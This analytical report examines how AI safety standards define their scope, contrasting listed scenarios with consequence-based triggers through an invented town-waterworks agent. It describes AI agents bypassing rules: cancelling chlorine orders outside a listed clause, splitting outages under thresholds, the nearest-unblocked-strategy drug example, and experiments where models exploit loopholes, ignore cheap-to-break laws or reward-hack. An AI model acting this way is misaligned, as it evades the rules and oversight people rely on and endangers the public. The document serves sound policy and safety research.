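# Defining the scope of AI safety standards: listed scenarios, consequences, and the bypass of lists

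## What a scope definition is and the ways to write one

An AI safety standard is a set of rules that developers or operators of AI systems follow because a law requires them to or because they have agreed to. It has a triggering condition, which determines when the rules apply, and obligations, which state what somebody must do once they apply. In the rule "if a model can break into computer networks without human help, its developer must bring in outside testers before release", everything up to the comma is the trigger, and the rest is the obligation.

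A standard's scope definition determines whether its duties apply to a given system, action or risk. Drafters can write it in two basic ways. A scenario-based scope names uses, actions or courses of events, while a consequence-based scope describes the harm they want to prevent by its kind, size and likelihood, however it comes about. Legislators faced the problem of defining scope before AI, in the control of drugs and chemical weapons.

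### Trigger and obligation

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC keep the two parts separate. Their drafting rules, ISO/IEC (2021), require the first clause of every standard to be headed "Scope". This clause sets the limits of what the document applies to and may not contain requirements. The Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions*, a guide for drafters of federal law, similarly advises keeping rules of conduct out of definitions. It adds that the definition of a word fundamental to an Act amounts to a provision on where the Act applies, and that drafters should consider moving it to the front, where readers will see it. The Canada Wildlife Act, for example, replaced its definition of "wildlife" with a provision on the animals, plants and habitats to which the Act applies.

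*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for legislative staff, found that in AI law, companion terms such as "deployer" or "high-risk system" often determine who has duties and when, rather than the term "AI" itself.

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides scope into four kinds: material (what the rules govern), personal (whom they bind), territorial (where they apply) and temporal (when they apply). The choice between defining scope by scenarios and defining it by consequences concerns material scope.

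Many rule-makers don't define the models they regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked at laws and policies on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, and found that 58 percent of them set provisions for such models without defining them. Only five of the twenty binding instruments had a definition. Even careful definitions can differ. The European Union and South Korea both use a numerical threshold, and a model that falls between the two thresholds counts as a systemic risk in the EU but is outside Korea's class. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) points out that a company facing an undefined term may do more than the law requires out of caution, or unknowingly do less and be penalized. Undefined terms also harm the public through litigation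 and weaker protection.

### Schuett's tests for a good definition

Schuett noticed that scholars kept invoking requirements for legal definitions without explaining where those requirements came from. He collected six and traced each to EU or US law or to good legislative practice.

| Test | What a definition should do | Where the test comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leave out cases that need no regulation, given the rule's aim | Principle of proportionality |
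| Not under-inclusive | Take in the cases that the aim requires | Effectiveness |
| Precision | Give a clear answer on whether a case falls under it | Legal certainty (EU), vagueness doctrine (US) |
| Understandability | Follow ordinary usage, so that in principle non-experts can apply it | Legal certainty (EU), vagueness doctrine (US) |
| Practicability | Allow a decision with little effort, from information people usually have | Good legislative practice |
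| Flexibility | Rest on elements that technical progress is unlikely to overturn | Good legislative practice |

The tests do not all carry the same legal weight. A rule that breaches proportionality or legal certainty can be void, while one that is merely impractical remains in force and causes problems.

Several AI laws apply only to models above a threshold of training compute, the total amount of calculation used to build a model. This common trigger can fail the first two tests together. Compute is a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the harm itself. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each error. A bot that spreads misinformation may need little compute, so the threshold misses it and is under-inclusive. A climate model may need a great deal, so the same threshold can cover a harmless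 scientific program and is over-inclusive. Changing the threshold does not help much, because lowering it covers more climate models and raising it misses more bots.

Schuett concluded that "AI" does not work as a scope term because it is both over-inclusive and vague, and that drafters should start from the risks they want to reduce. He then applied the tests to three causes of risk: technical approaches, applications and capabilities. Of these, applications, such as facial recognition for the police, are closest to what a scenario-based scope lists. Schuett rated them precise, understandable and practicable, but under-inclusive, because systems in the same application can carry different risks. He also doubted their flexibility, because new applications will almost certainly appear.

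Schuett did not apply the six tests to definitions based on harm. The closest he came was a capability taken from EU data protection law, the ability to make decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The tests can therefore be applied to consequence-based definitions, but his ratings do not cover them.

### An example: the town waterworks

Suppose a town lets an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own through software tools, run its water supply. The agent operates the valves and pumps, sets the dose of disinfecting chlorine, and buys supplies. The town council wants a person to approve dangerous actions before the agent takes them, and is considering two drafts of a standard, both invented for this example.

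> Clause A. The agent must obtain a human operator's approval before it (a) opens a valve, (b) changes the chlorine dosing, or (c) stops a pump.

> Clause B. The agent must obtain a human operator's approval before it takes any action that could foreseeably deprive more than 10,000 people of safe water for more than 24 hours.

The obligation is identical. Only the trigger differs.

Now the agent, told to cut costs, cancels the standing order for chlorine. Clause A does not apply, because the agent has not opened a valve, stopped a pump or changed the dosing setting. When the chlorine runs out, the town's water is no longer safe to drink. Clause B applied from the moment the agent moved to cancel the order, provided that the waterworks serves more than 10,000 people and that a competent person could have foreseen a day-long loss of safe water. Causing the harm through an action outside the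 scope, as the agent does under Clause A, is a bypass, even if the agent has no bad intent.

Clause A also covers harmless actions. If the agent wants to open a valve for two minutes to flush a pipe, it must wait for a human, even though nobody's water is at risk. But anyone can apply Clause A, because an operator can see at once from the agent's log whether it has opened a valve. To apply Clause B, the operator has to know how long the chlorine will last, whether another supplier could deliver in time and how many households depend on the plant. On Schuett's tests, Clause A is more precise and practicable, while Clause B is less under-inclusive. This is an instance of the trade-off that lawyers discuss as rules versus standards.

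### Two distinctions, four combinations

Clauses A and B differ in two ways that are easy to confuse. First, A is about actions, while B is about a harm. Second, A is a closed list that covers only what it names, while B is an open, general description, so the reader has to work out what falls under it. A drafter can make these two choices independently.

Small words often decide whether a list is closed. In Canadian federal drafting, "means" normally introduces an exhaustive definition, and "includes" introduces one that extends a word's ordinary meaning. The NSW Parliamentary Counsel's Office's *DP5* (2017), a practice guide from New South Wales, gives standard wordings for both and for mixtures such as "means …, including …". Where a list has no such signal, courts can apply a presumption called *expressio unius*. California Globe's *Canon of Statutory Construction* explains that mentioning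 particular items, with no catch-all after them, suggests that the legislature meant to exclude the rest. Clause A has no "such as" and no catch-all, so a court would probably read it as closed.

Here are all four combinations, written for the same waterworks and applied to the cancelled chlorine order.

| Combination | Sample clause: the agent needs approval before … | Does it cover the cancelled order? |
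|---|---|---|
| Closed list of actions | it opens a valve, changes the chlorine dosing or stops a pump (Clause A) | No |
| Open description of conduct | it takes any action outside the normal running of the waterworks | Arguable |
| Closed list of harms | it takes any action that could foreseeably cause a burst main, a flooded street or a leak of chlorine gas | No |
| Open description of harm | it takes any action that could foreseeably deprive more than 10,000 people of safe water for over 24 hours (Clause B) | Yes |

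The trigger in the third row is a consequence, but it still doesn't cover the cancelled order, because "undrinkable water" isn't on the list. Defining scope by harm doesn't by itself prevent a list from missing cases. The second row may well cover the cancelled order, but agents cancel orders every week, and reasonable people could disagree about whether this cancellation was "normal".

Clause B also has limits. It covers water that becomes unsafe or stops flowing for any reason, whether a drained tower or missing disinfectant. But it doesn't cover an action that floods the high street without affecting the drinking water, or one that cuts off water to 9,000 people for a week.

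The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, uses several of these forms in its definitions, which appear in the European Commission's online edition of *Article 3*. It defines a "serious incident" by a closed list of harms: an incident or malfunction counts if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" by an open description of conduct, which covers any use contrary to a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, without naming particular misuses. Its definition of "systemic risk" is an open description of harm that extends to foreseeable negative effects on "the society as a whole".

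A halfway form, the illustrative list, gives examples of a wider category and also covers members it doesn't name. *Recital 110*, in the explanatory preamble to the European Union's AI Act, uses one for systemic risks, which "include, but are not limited to" major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and several other harms.

Incident reporting shows the practical difference between closed and open definitions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares the Act's list with the definition used by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The database's definition covers any alleged "harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. Suppose an operator notices the cancelled order and reinstates it with a day to spare. The database's definition would include this episode, but the Act's would not, because none of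 the four results has followed.

### Before or after the harm

A rule works ex ante if it applies before any harm has occurred, and ex post if it applies afterwards, typically through liability or penalties. Clause A works ex ante because an operator can tell in advance that an action will open a valve. Clause B works ex ante only because of the words "could foreseeably". Without them, the clause would cover actions that *deprive* people of water, and nobody could tell whether it applied until people had lost their water. A duty to seek approval would then make no sense, and the council would have to replace it with a fine or a duty to pay compensation.

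Consequences can appear in a rule's obligation as well as in its trigger. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a 2018 chapter on safety rules for hazardous industries, separates commands to use certain means, such as "install a particular type of valve", from commands to reach certain ends, such as limiting sulphur dioxide emissions to a set level. It also separates commands aimed at one cause of a problem from commands aimed at the whole problem. Clause B has a consequence in its trigger and a means, human approval, in its obligation. The obligation in the US Occupational Safety and Health Act, by contrast, is to reach an end, since employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

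The National Academies group such general duties with liability for damage, as in the US statutes that make offshore operators pay for oil spills. Liability arises after the damage, but the prospect of it can change how people behave beforehand. The Academies give the example of cleaners putting out a sign on a wet floor so that nobody slips. Wang and colleagues generally favour rules about applications and consequences over rules about technology, but they accept that remedies after the fact may be inadequate where the damage would be catastrophic or irreversible.

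If a controller can only open valves, set doses and stop pumps, a list of those three actions covers every way it can do damage. An agent built on a general-purpose model can also send emails, place orders and write new software. Wang and colleagues observe that even the developers of such models cannot foresee many of their eventual uses, so a drafter is very unlikely to list every action that could leave a town without safe water.

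## Why a list of scenarios invites unlisted actions

An incomplete list does no damage as long as nobody takes the harmful actions missing from it. According to the bypass argument, somebody will, and the list itself gives them a reason to. The argument has five premises:

1. An actor can reach its goal in many ways, several of them harmful.
2. The list names only some of the harmful ways.
3. At least one unlisted harmful way costs the actor little more than the listed ones.
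4. The actor can find it.
5. Sanctions attach only to listed actions.

If all five are true, the actor, whether a person, a company or an AI agent, switches to an unlisted action that causes the same harm.

### A model with three actions

Suppose the agent that runs the town waterworks earns points for saving money. Cutting the chlorine dose, which Clause A lists, earns 10 points, and cancelling the chlorine order, which it doesn't list, earns 9. Both actions make the water equally unsafe. The best harmless saving, a cheaper electricity contract, earns 7. The town deducts 5 points whenever the agent takes a listed action without approval. Asking first wouldn't help, because the operator would refuse. The agent picks the action that leaves it with the most points.

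| Action | No rule | Only the dose is on the list | Both harmful actions are on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the chlorine dose (harmful) | 10 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Cancel the chlorine order (harmful) | 9 | 9 | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| Switch electricity contract (harmless) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| The agent's choice | Cuts the dose | Cancels the order | Switches contract |

If the town lists only the dose, it gets unsafe water just as it did with no rule, and the only difference is that the agent earns one point less. Listing both actions prevents the harm. Listing only the cancelled order would not, because the agent would go back to cutting the dose.

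A heavier penalty can't fix the short list. Even if the town deducted 500 points for cutting the dose, the agent would still cancel the order and earn 9 points. The size of the penalty matters only once both actions are on the list. The deduction then has to exceed 3 points, because the most profitable harmful action is worth 3 points more than the harmless one.

The short list would look like a success if we only counted violations, because the agent never cuts the dose again. *Evading international law* (2017) describes evasion as a false positive because it looks like genuine compliance but can have the effect of a violation.

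### Where the premises can fail

The first two premises almost certainly hold for an agent built on a general-purpose model, but not for the simple valve-and-pump controller, because Clause A lists every action that controller can take.

How much the agent loses by switching is less certain. Cancelling the order scores one point less than cutting the dose. If the supplier charged a cancellation fee worth another 3 points, the agent would choose the electricity contract instead. But people can often find a close substitute. Law professor Leo Katz and economist Alvaro Sandroni collect examples. In many US states a corporation may not reimburse an officer who is liable for breaching duties to it, but it may buy insurance that covers the same liability. Katz and Sandroni (2022) point out in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it* that, over time, the premiums can come close to what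 the insurer pays out.

Searching also takes effort. If finding the cancellation route took effort worth more than 2 points, the agent would do better to take the electricity contract and stop looking. The effort required protects a list only until somebody finds the route, because others can then copy it.

Most real actors also face penalties outside the list. Suppose the town could sue over unsafe water, and the expected loss from a lawsuit lowered the agent's score by 3 points. Cancelling the order would then be worth 6 points, less than the electricity contract. So a short list that would fail on its own can work when combined with general liability. Liability is poor protection against catastrophes, though.

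### Ninety-five routes out of a hundred

Suppose the list covers 95 of the 100 routes to a harm. An actor who knows all 100 will consider the other five. If even one of them serves the actor's goals better than the best harmless action, the actor will take it and the list will not prevent the harm.

Accidents, such as a faulty meter letting the chlorine run out, are not aimed at the routes the drafters forgot. If people follow the rules, a list that omits five of the 100 routes prevents 95 percent of accidents when they are spread evenly over the routes, and half when half of them happen through the missing five. A drafter concerned only with accidents should therefore list the most common ones first, and each entry will prevent some.

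Many actors fall somewhere in between, trying a few things and then stopping. An actor might try routes at random, never repeating one. If its first attempt has a 5 percent chance of hitting an unlisted route, its chance of finding at least one is 42 percent after ten attempts and 97 percent after fifty. The value of "95 percent coverage" therefore depends heavily on the actor, since the same list can protect well against a careless operator and hardly at all against a persistent searcher.

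### The nearest unblocked strategy

AI alignment researchers met the same problem when considering how to constrain a single system. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes what happens when programmers forbid one bad behaviour at a time. If a system rates action X as best and the programmers penalise X, the next-best action may be the one most similar to X that escapes the penalty.

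In Yudkowsky's example, an AI has the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. After its programmers make it more capable, it plans to give people heroin. They deduct 100 units of utility for that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise the other prohibited drugs too, and it begins to research a new one, as underground chemists do. When they penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, the AI plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After the programmers patch the last of these plans, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage, and the problem seems solved. By the time it discovers that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates, it has become too capable for anyone to edit.

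In round *i*, the system has preferences *U*ᵢ and reaches an optimum *X*ᵢ that people dislike. They add a penalty term *P*ᵢ, which gives new preferences *U*ᵢ₊₁, and the behaviour becomes acceptable. When the system's options next expand, it reaches *X*ᵢ₊₁, which resembles *X*ᵢ and differs only as much as needed to avoid the penalty *P*ᵢ. The delay is dangerous because a patch can pass every test today and fail after the next gain in capability.

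Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko played in a naval wargame in the early 1980s. It had to keep part of its fleet away from the battle as fuel tenders. It used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships at the front, which the rules allowed. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to slow the swap down, but by Lenat's account the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, including one that let a damaged ship sink itself so that it would not slow the fleet.

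Yudkowsky gives three preconditions for the problem:

- The system must be searching for whatever serves its goal, so that blocking one answer sends it on to another.
- The domain must be too rich for anyone to describe every neighbouring option. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square works almost like the centre. Nobody can do the same for every chemical that works almost like heroin.
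- The programmers must lack an exact definition of what they value. Chess is rich too, but checkmate has an exact definition, so a programmer can aim a chess program at winning and needn't forbid bad moves one by one.

Yudkowsky concludes that an AI should work within a set of approved strategies, rather than among all conceivable strategies minus a blacklist. An approved list can have gaps too, but any action that nobody thought of then needs permission instead of being allowed by default. If the waterworks agent had needed approval for everything except six routine actions, it would have had to ask before cancelling the chlorine order, but also before doing many harmless things.

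Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that he mostly agreed. But he thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system that maximises a written goal and then rules out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because such a design "looks totally doomed". He saw the problem as a reason to abandon that way of building AI, rather than a difficulty that reasonable developers would run into. Yudkowsky suspected that their real disagreement was about whether advanced systems will search a rich space for the best option. He expected such systems to do so, including the approval-based agents that Christiano favoured.

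A developer can take Christiano's solution and choose another design, but a legislature can't. The companies it regulates and the agents they deploy already have goals, and a law that lists forbidden actions adds penalties on top of them, which is much the same design that Christiano thought was bound to fail.

Alignment researchers have also discussed treating patches as examples. If a cleaning robot breaks a white vase and its owner forbids breaking white vases, it might break a blue one next, then a red one. Ideally, the robot would infer from the early patches that it should leave all vases alone, as most children would. The more ambitious hope is that a varied enough set of patches would let a system infer restrictions that nobody wrote down, such as not locking up small children. Nobody knows how many patches that would take, or whether the system might instead learn to manipulate the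 people who write them. Yudkowsky doubts the approach would work. "Poisonous" is a single word to a human, but the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated shape, which he thinks human-labelled examples are unlikely to capture.

In legal terms, the proposal turns an exhaustive list into an illustrative one. The agent itself would have to extend the list to unnamed cases, a job usually done by courts.

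### Evasion in law

Lawyers have studied the problem in people for much longer. Buell (2011), in *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, observes that a law with sanctions gives people both an incentive to change their conduct and guidance on how to do it. Sometimes the result is deterrence, as when the waterworks agent changes its electricity contract instead of cutting the dose, but the law has failed if the new conduct is as objectionable as the old.

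Buell criticizes the three usual responses to evasion. Tolerating it is a mistake where much of the harmful activity is at the edge of a rule or moving toward it. Adding one narrow rule after another is burdensome and may still leave the law behind the evaders. Broad standards catch people who don't deserve punishment and give officials too much discretion. Buell prefers to identify evaders by their state of mind, as some good-faith doctrines already do.

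Doreen McBarnet, a sociologist of law, interviewed bankers, lawyers, accountants and regulators over about 25 years. She uses the term "creative compliance" for following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Her main case in *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?* (McBarnet, 2010) is banking before the 2008 crisis. The Basel agreement of 1988 required banks to hold capital against losses and gave the most credit to "tier 1" capital. Shareholders' equity is the prime example, because a bank never has to repay it. Within a year, a bank had devised preference shares that could claim tier 1 status because they were legally permanent, but that the bank could in practice redeem after five years.

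New rules met the same response. After the energy company Enron collapsed, US accounting rules required a company to put certain separate entities on its own balance sheet if it held a majority of their risks and benefits. In a 2003 research note, one bank suggested spreading the risks and benefits among so many parties that nobody held a majority. In McBarnet's view, clear definitions and thresholds are especially useful for this kind of avoidance.

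McBarnet does not think general wording is enough to stop firms from avoiding rules. UK company law required accounts to give a "true and fair view", and the chairman of the accounting standards board said repeatedly that this requirement should override technical compliance with specific rules. McBarnet and Christopher Whelan studied the panel that enforced the standards and reported in 1999 that it had never used the requirement to reject accounts that technically complied. If nobody enforces a general clause, firms only have to satisfy the specific rules. Her interviews are good evidence of how and why well-advised firms avoid rules, but they don't show how often this happens or whether smaller actors do the same.

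Katz and Sandroni prove that every reasonable legal system is open to circumvention, whether or not it uses lists. They treat the law as a function that takes the options a person has and returns the legal ones. Killing an attacker is legal only when the victim cannot escape, so a person who wants to kill an attacker can make it legal by first removing their own escape route. The only laws immune to every such manoeuvre are "strict" ones, under which an action's legality never depends on the alternatives. A wholly strict legal system would have to give up self-defence, necessity and duress.

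Clause A is strict in this sense, because opening a valve without approval is a breach whatever else the agent could have done. Nobody can make a listed action permissible by changing the options, but the agent bypasses the clause by taking an unlisted action. Replacing the list with a general description closes that gap but may open the one that Katz and Sandroni describe, because whether an action is a breach then depends on circumstances that the actor can change. Thresholds have a similar weakness. People split payments to stay below the amount that a bank must report, and an agent could split one shutdown into several that each affect 9,000 people, below Clause B's threshold of 10,000.

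Actors can also try to escape the scope of a whole law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) applies the term "avoision", which Katz coined from "avoidance" and "evasion", to the EU AI Act. The Act covers systems that are "machine-based" and operate with some autonomy, and the paper argues that a company might add superficial human involvement so that its product seems to fall outside that definition.

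### Do language models find and use gaps?

All of this evidence comes from people with time and legal advice. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 put language models in the same position.

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models the goal of keeping as many objects as possible, which conflicted with a requirement to comply with a user who vaguely asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000. When asked separately, it always answered that the user wanted more than one, so it had not misunderstood the request. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen models usually gave more. In a card game with ambiguous scoring rules, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the ambiguity more than the other closed models, though far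 from consistently, so a model's restraint in one setting did not reliably predict its behaviour in another.

Statutes are harder to exploit than a request for some gold rings. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on 36 known strategies for reducing US taxes. Each model received the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and had to produce a complete strategy, which a tax expert graded. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working strategy in 11 of the 36 cases and Claude 3.5 in 7. One of o1-preview's strategies appears to have been new. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The researchers had also already picked out the passages of law that mattered. Even so, a success rate below one in three is enough for an actor who can make many attempts and has an expert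 to check them.

In that experiment, the models looked for tax strategies because they were prompted to. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models find gaps unprompted. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes authorities later closed. They removed the later amendments, gave a model the old rules and a scoring scheme, and trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, the researchers patched the rules and continued.

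The model rediscovered 61 percent of the historical loopholes, and 91 percent of the strategies it found matched one of them. Four other models, trained the same way, rediscovered between 46 and 52 percent. Multiplying the penalties by as much as 20 delayed the first discovery but hardly changed the total number of loopholes found, as the three-action model predicts for penalties that don't apply to the unlisted route. Liu and colleagues continued the experiment for 100 rounds in five environments, and loopholes kept accumulating. Later strategies often reused earlier mechanisms in language that better fitted the patches, so the pattern Yudkowsky had imagined appeared in an actual system.

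The 61 percent calls for caution because the historical loopholes were public knowledge, and the model may have read about them before the experiment. Sampling many plans from the same model, with no further training, already recovered 54 percent. In the 20 rule systems set in invented worlds, sampling did better than training, at 61 percent to 52. Much of the ability was therefore present before training, and the clearest advantage of training was that the model kept finding loopholes in realistic rules as patches accumulated. Another language model simulated society and scored the results, and Liu and colleagues present their findings as evidence of a mechanism rather than a measure of real-world damage.

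The three-action model also assumes that the actor compares benefit with sanction. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this with twelve AI models acting as purchasing assistants. The cheapest supplier with an environmental certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without one charged $2,800. When the prompt simply stated that the law required certified suppliers, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100 percent to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 percent to 48 percent for Gemma 4 31B, while five models stayed at 100 percent.

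Some models, then, treat a small fine as a price, while others comply when simply commanded to. Even Gemini 3 Flash did not consistently weigh the fine against the saving. When the prompt described certification as optional but a large fine as likely, it chose a certified supplier only 18 percent of the time, although the expected fine was far higher than the saving. These models were breaking a rule openly, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that obeys the exact wording of a command would also follow its purpose in cases the wording doesn't cover.

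### Avoidance, new technology and omission

A harmful action can be missing from a list for different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

In deliberate avoidance, the actor knows the list and chooses an action because it isn't on it. The list therefore changes what the actor does, as it did for the banks McBarnet described. Adding the new action to the list may only lead the actor to choose another unlisted one.

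New technology creates actions that did not exist when the drafters wrote the list. Wang and colleagues give the example of newer techniques that produce genetically modified crops without recombinant DNA, the method that the older rules defined. The developers of such a technique may have wanted only better crops, or they may also have wanted to avoid the rules. The legal scholar Dan Burk uses the term "perverse innovations" for inventions that comply with the text of a regulation but avoid its intended outcome. Katz and Sandroni describe a manufacturer whose staff negligently cause accidents at a predictable rate. If it replaces them with the best available machine, which has the same accident rate, the manufacturer may escape liability altogether, because nobody has been negligent and the machine isn't defective.

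An honest omission is an existing route to harm that the drafters overlooked. It can cause harm without anyone exploiting it, as when a new employee at the waterworks cancels the chlorine order by mistake. Adding it to the list improves safety, because someone who errs by accident won't look for an unlisted route instead.

AI agents blur these categories. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, nobody told the model to look for loopholes, and the waterworks agent cancels the order only because that saves money. The outcome is the same as with deliberate avoidance, but perhaps nobody intended it. Buell's remedy is therefore hard to apply, because a court looking for bad faith in the operator or the developer might find that neither had ever thought of this way around the rule.

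Drafters can search for gaps too. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype in which simulated agents exposed a loophole in a tax law, and proposes that public bodies test every new law this way. The main obstacle was that language models could not yet turn legal text into formal rules well enough. Liu and colleagues likewise suggest using their method to test rules before they take effect, with human experts checking what it finds. Such tests are best at catching accidental omissions. They can also reveal some ways people might avoid a rule, but not ways that depend on technology nobody has invented.

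### When a list holds

A list can be complete in a closed domain. The developers of the AI model MiMo-V2.6 wanted to stop it from cheating on software-repair tasks during training. After removing the exploits they knew about, they set a separate agent to look for more. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the agent found many they had missed. They fixed those and repeated the process until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any of the environments. This was possible because they controlled the environments and could rerun the search after every fix. A regulator has no such control over the outside world. Even in this case, the result shows only that this particular agent could find no more exploits, and others may remain.

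Blocking known routes can also work well against actors that aren't looking very hard for others. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often AI agents exploited the test environment instead of doing the task properly. Closing known gaps, for example by restricting access to files, cut the rate from 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. Unlike the agent in the MiMo project, these agents were not there to hunt for exploits, and most of them evidently did not look for another shortcut when the easy ones were gone.

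A list can work even in an open domain if the unlisted alternatives are too expensive or slow to be worth the agent's while. If every unlisted way of making the town's water unsafe earned the agent fewer than 7 points, it would choose the cheaper electricity contract, however many such ways there were. A drafter can therefore leave out routes that are expensive or slow, as long as they stay that way. A list written when an attack took a team of specialists several months may fail once an AI agent can do the same work in an afternoon.

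## Defining scope by consequences, and acting before the harm

A drafter who can't list every way a town could lose its safe water can describe the loss instead, as Clause B does. A complete definition of this kind requires seven decisions, and Clause B, which is one sentence long, covers only some of them.

### The parts of a consequence-based definition

| Part | What the drafter decides | What Clause B provides |
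|---|---|---|
| Protected interest | What the rule protects | People's supply of safe water |
| Size threshold | How much harm is enough | More than 10,000 people for more than 24 hours |
| Unit of counting | Which harms to add together | Those of a single action |
| Causal contribution | How the system must contribute to the harm | The action must "deprive" people of water |
| Probability | How likely the harm must be | "Could foreseeably" |
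| Reversibility | Whether lasting harm counts for more | Nothing beyond the 24 hours |
| Judge | Who decides whether an action meets the threshold | Nothing |

Clause B protects only safe drinking water, which is easy to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews how aviation, nuclear power and other industries limit risk. It suggests that regulators may want to begin with harms that are easy to measure, such as deaths, but should not neglect discrimination or disinformation just because they are harder to count.

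No calculation produces the figure of 10,000 people, and industries set very different limits. According to Koessler and colleagues, the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A single figure also applies equally to everyone. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. The town could likewise set a lower figure for hospitals, because 200 patients without clean water may be worse off than a whole suburb without it.

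Clause B gives little weight to whether anyone can undo the harm. It covers a 25-hour outage and an action that permanently ruins the town's only aquifer, but not an action that permanently cuts off 9,000 people. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, study loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. They place each scenario on separate axes for severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They also found that existing definitions disagree about persistence. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't necessarily treat loss of control as irreversible, while the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement on research priorities, limits it to cases with no clear path to regaining control.

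Clause B also doesn't specify who judges whether an action could endanger the water supply. If the agent does, it decides when the rule applies to it. Companies that develop AI are in a similar position. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, note that without regulation these companies set the levels of risk that society accepts. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set them. Whoever judges, a threshold should be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same answer, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Clause B would probably fail this test, since two engineers looking at the same chlorine stock could disagree about what is foreseeable.

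### Small harms that add up

Suppose a law covers only single incidents that cause more than $1 billion in damage, a figure some US frontier AI laws use. Ten incidents of $150 million each would add up to $1.5 billion, but the law would cover none of them.

An actor can exploit this deliberately. The waterworks agent could split a shutdown to stay below Clause B's limit of 10,000 people, and it could avoid the 24-hour threshold in a similar way. It could cut off a district of 20,000 people for 23 hours, restore the supply for one hour, and repeat this for a week. The district would have water for only seven hours that week, but no single cut would last the 24 hours the clause requires.

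Harm often occurs in small pieces without anyone deliberately splitting it up. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) modelled the yearly harm that the most capable models could add through cyberattacks if they were publicly available. Nearly three quarters of the modelled total came from phishing, email fraud and common malware, mostly in events far too small to reach a $1 billion threshold for single incidents. That share depends on assumptions they chose for illustration, so it is not evidence of actual losses, but it shows how a rule that assesses each incident separately can miss a large total.

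The obvious fix is to add incidents together, but the drafter then has to specify which ones to include. Aviation regulators measure risk per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators measure it per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues point out that a shorter period or a narrower set of scenarios needs a stricter limit, because it covers a smaller share of the overall risk. US rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The overall level hardly changed, but a launch with a 50-in-a-million risk from debris and almost none from the other two would have failed under the old rule and passes under the new one.

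Adding up all the damage a model causes in a year would catch too much. If a model has 100 million users and its small mistakes cost each of them $10 a year, it causes $1 billion of damage without any incident that anyone would call a catastrophe. Adding up only incidents with a common cause is more precise, but people can dispute what the cause is. Ten outages might all come from a fault in the model, or from ten operators who each configured it badly.

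Diffuse harm is harder still, because each victim's share can be tiny, or the victims can be far apart. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) observes that risks to individuals can become catastrophic when they accumulate or are correlated, so that many people suffer the same failure at once. If 200 towns of 5,000 people use the same waterworks agent, and an update makes every copy cancel its chlorine orders, a million people lose safe water. But no single copy deprives more than 5,000 of them, so a council that applies Clause B to its own waterworks will find that it doesn't apply. The clause would have to cover the update, which is the developer's action rather than any one agent's.

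### Disputed causes and the advantage of not knowing

Under the usual legal test of causation, the but-for test, an action causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose the chlorine runs out because of the cancelled order, and on the same day a burst sewer contaminates the whole supply. Either event alone would have made the water unsafe, so on a strict but-for test neither caused the harm.

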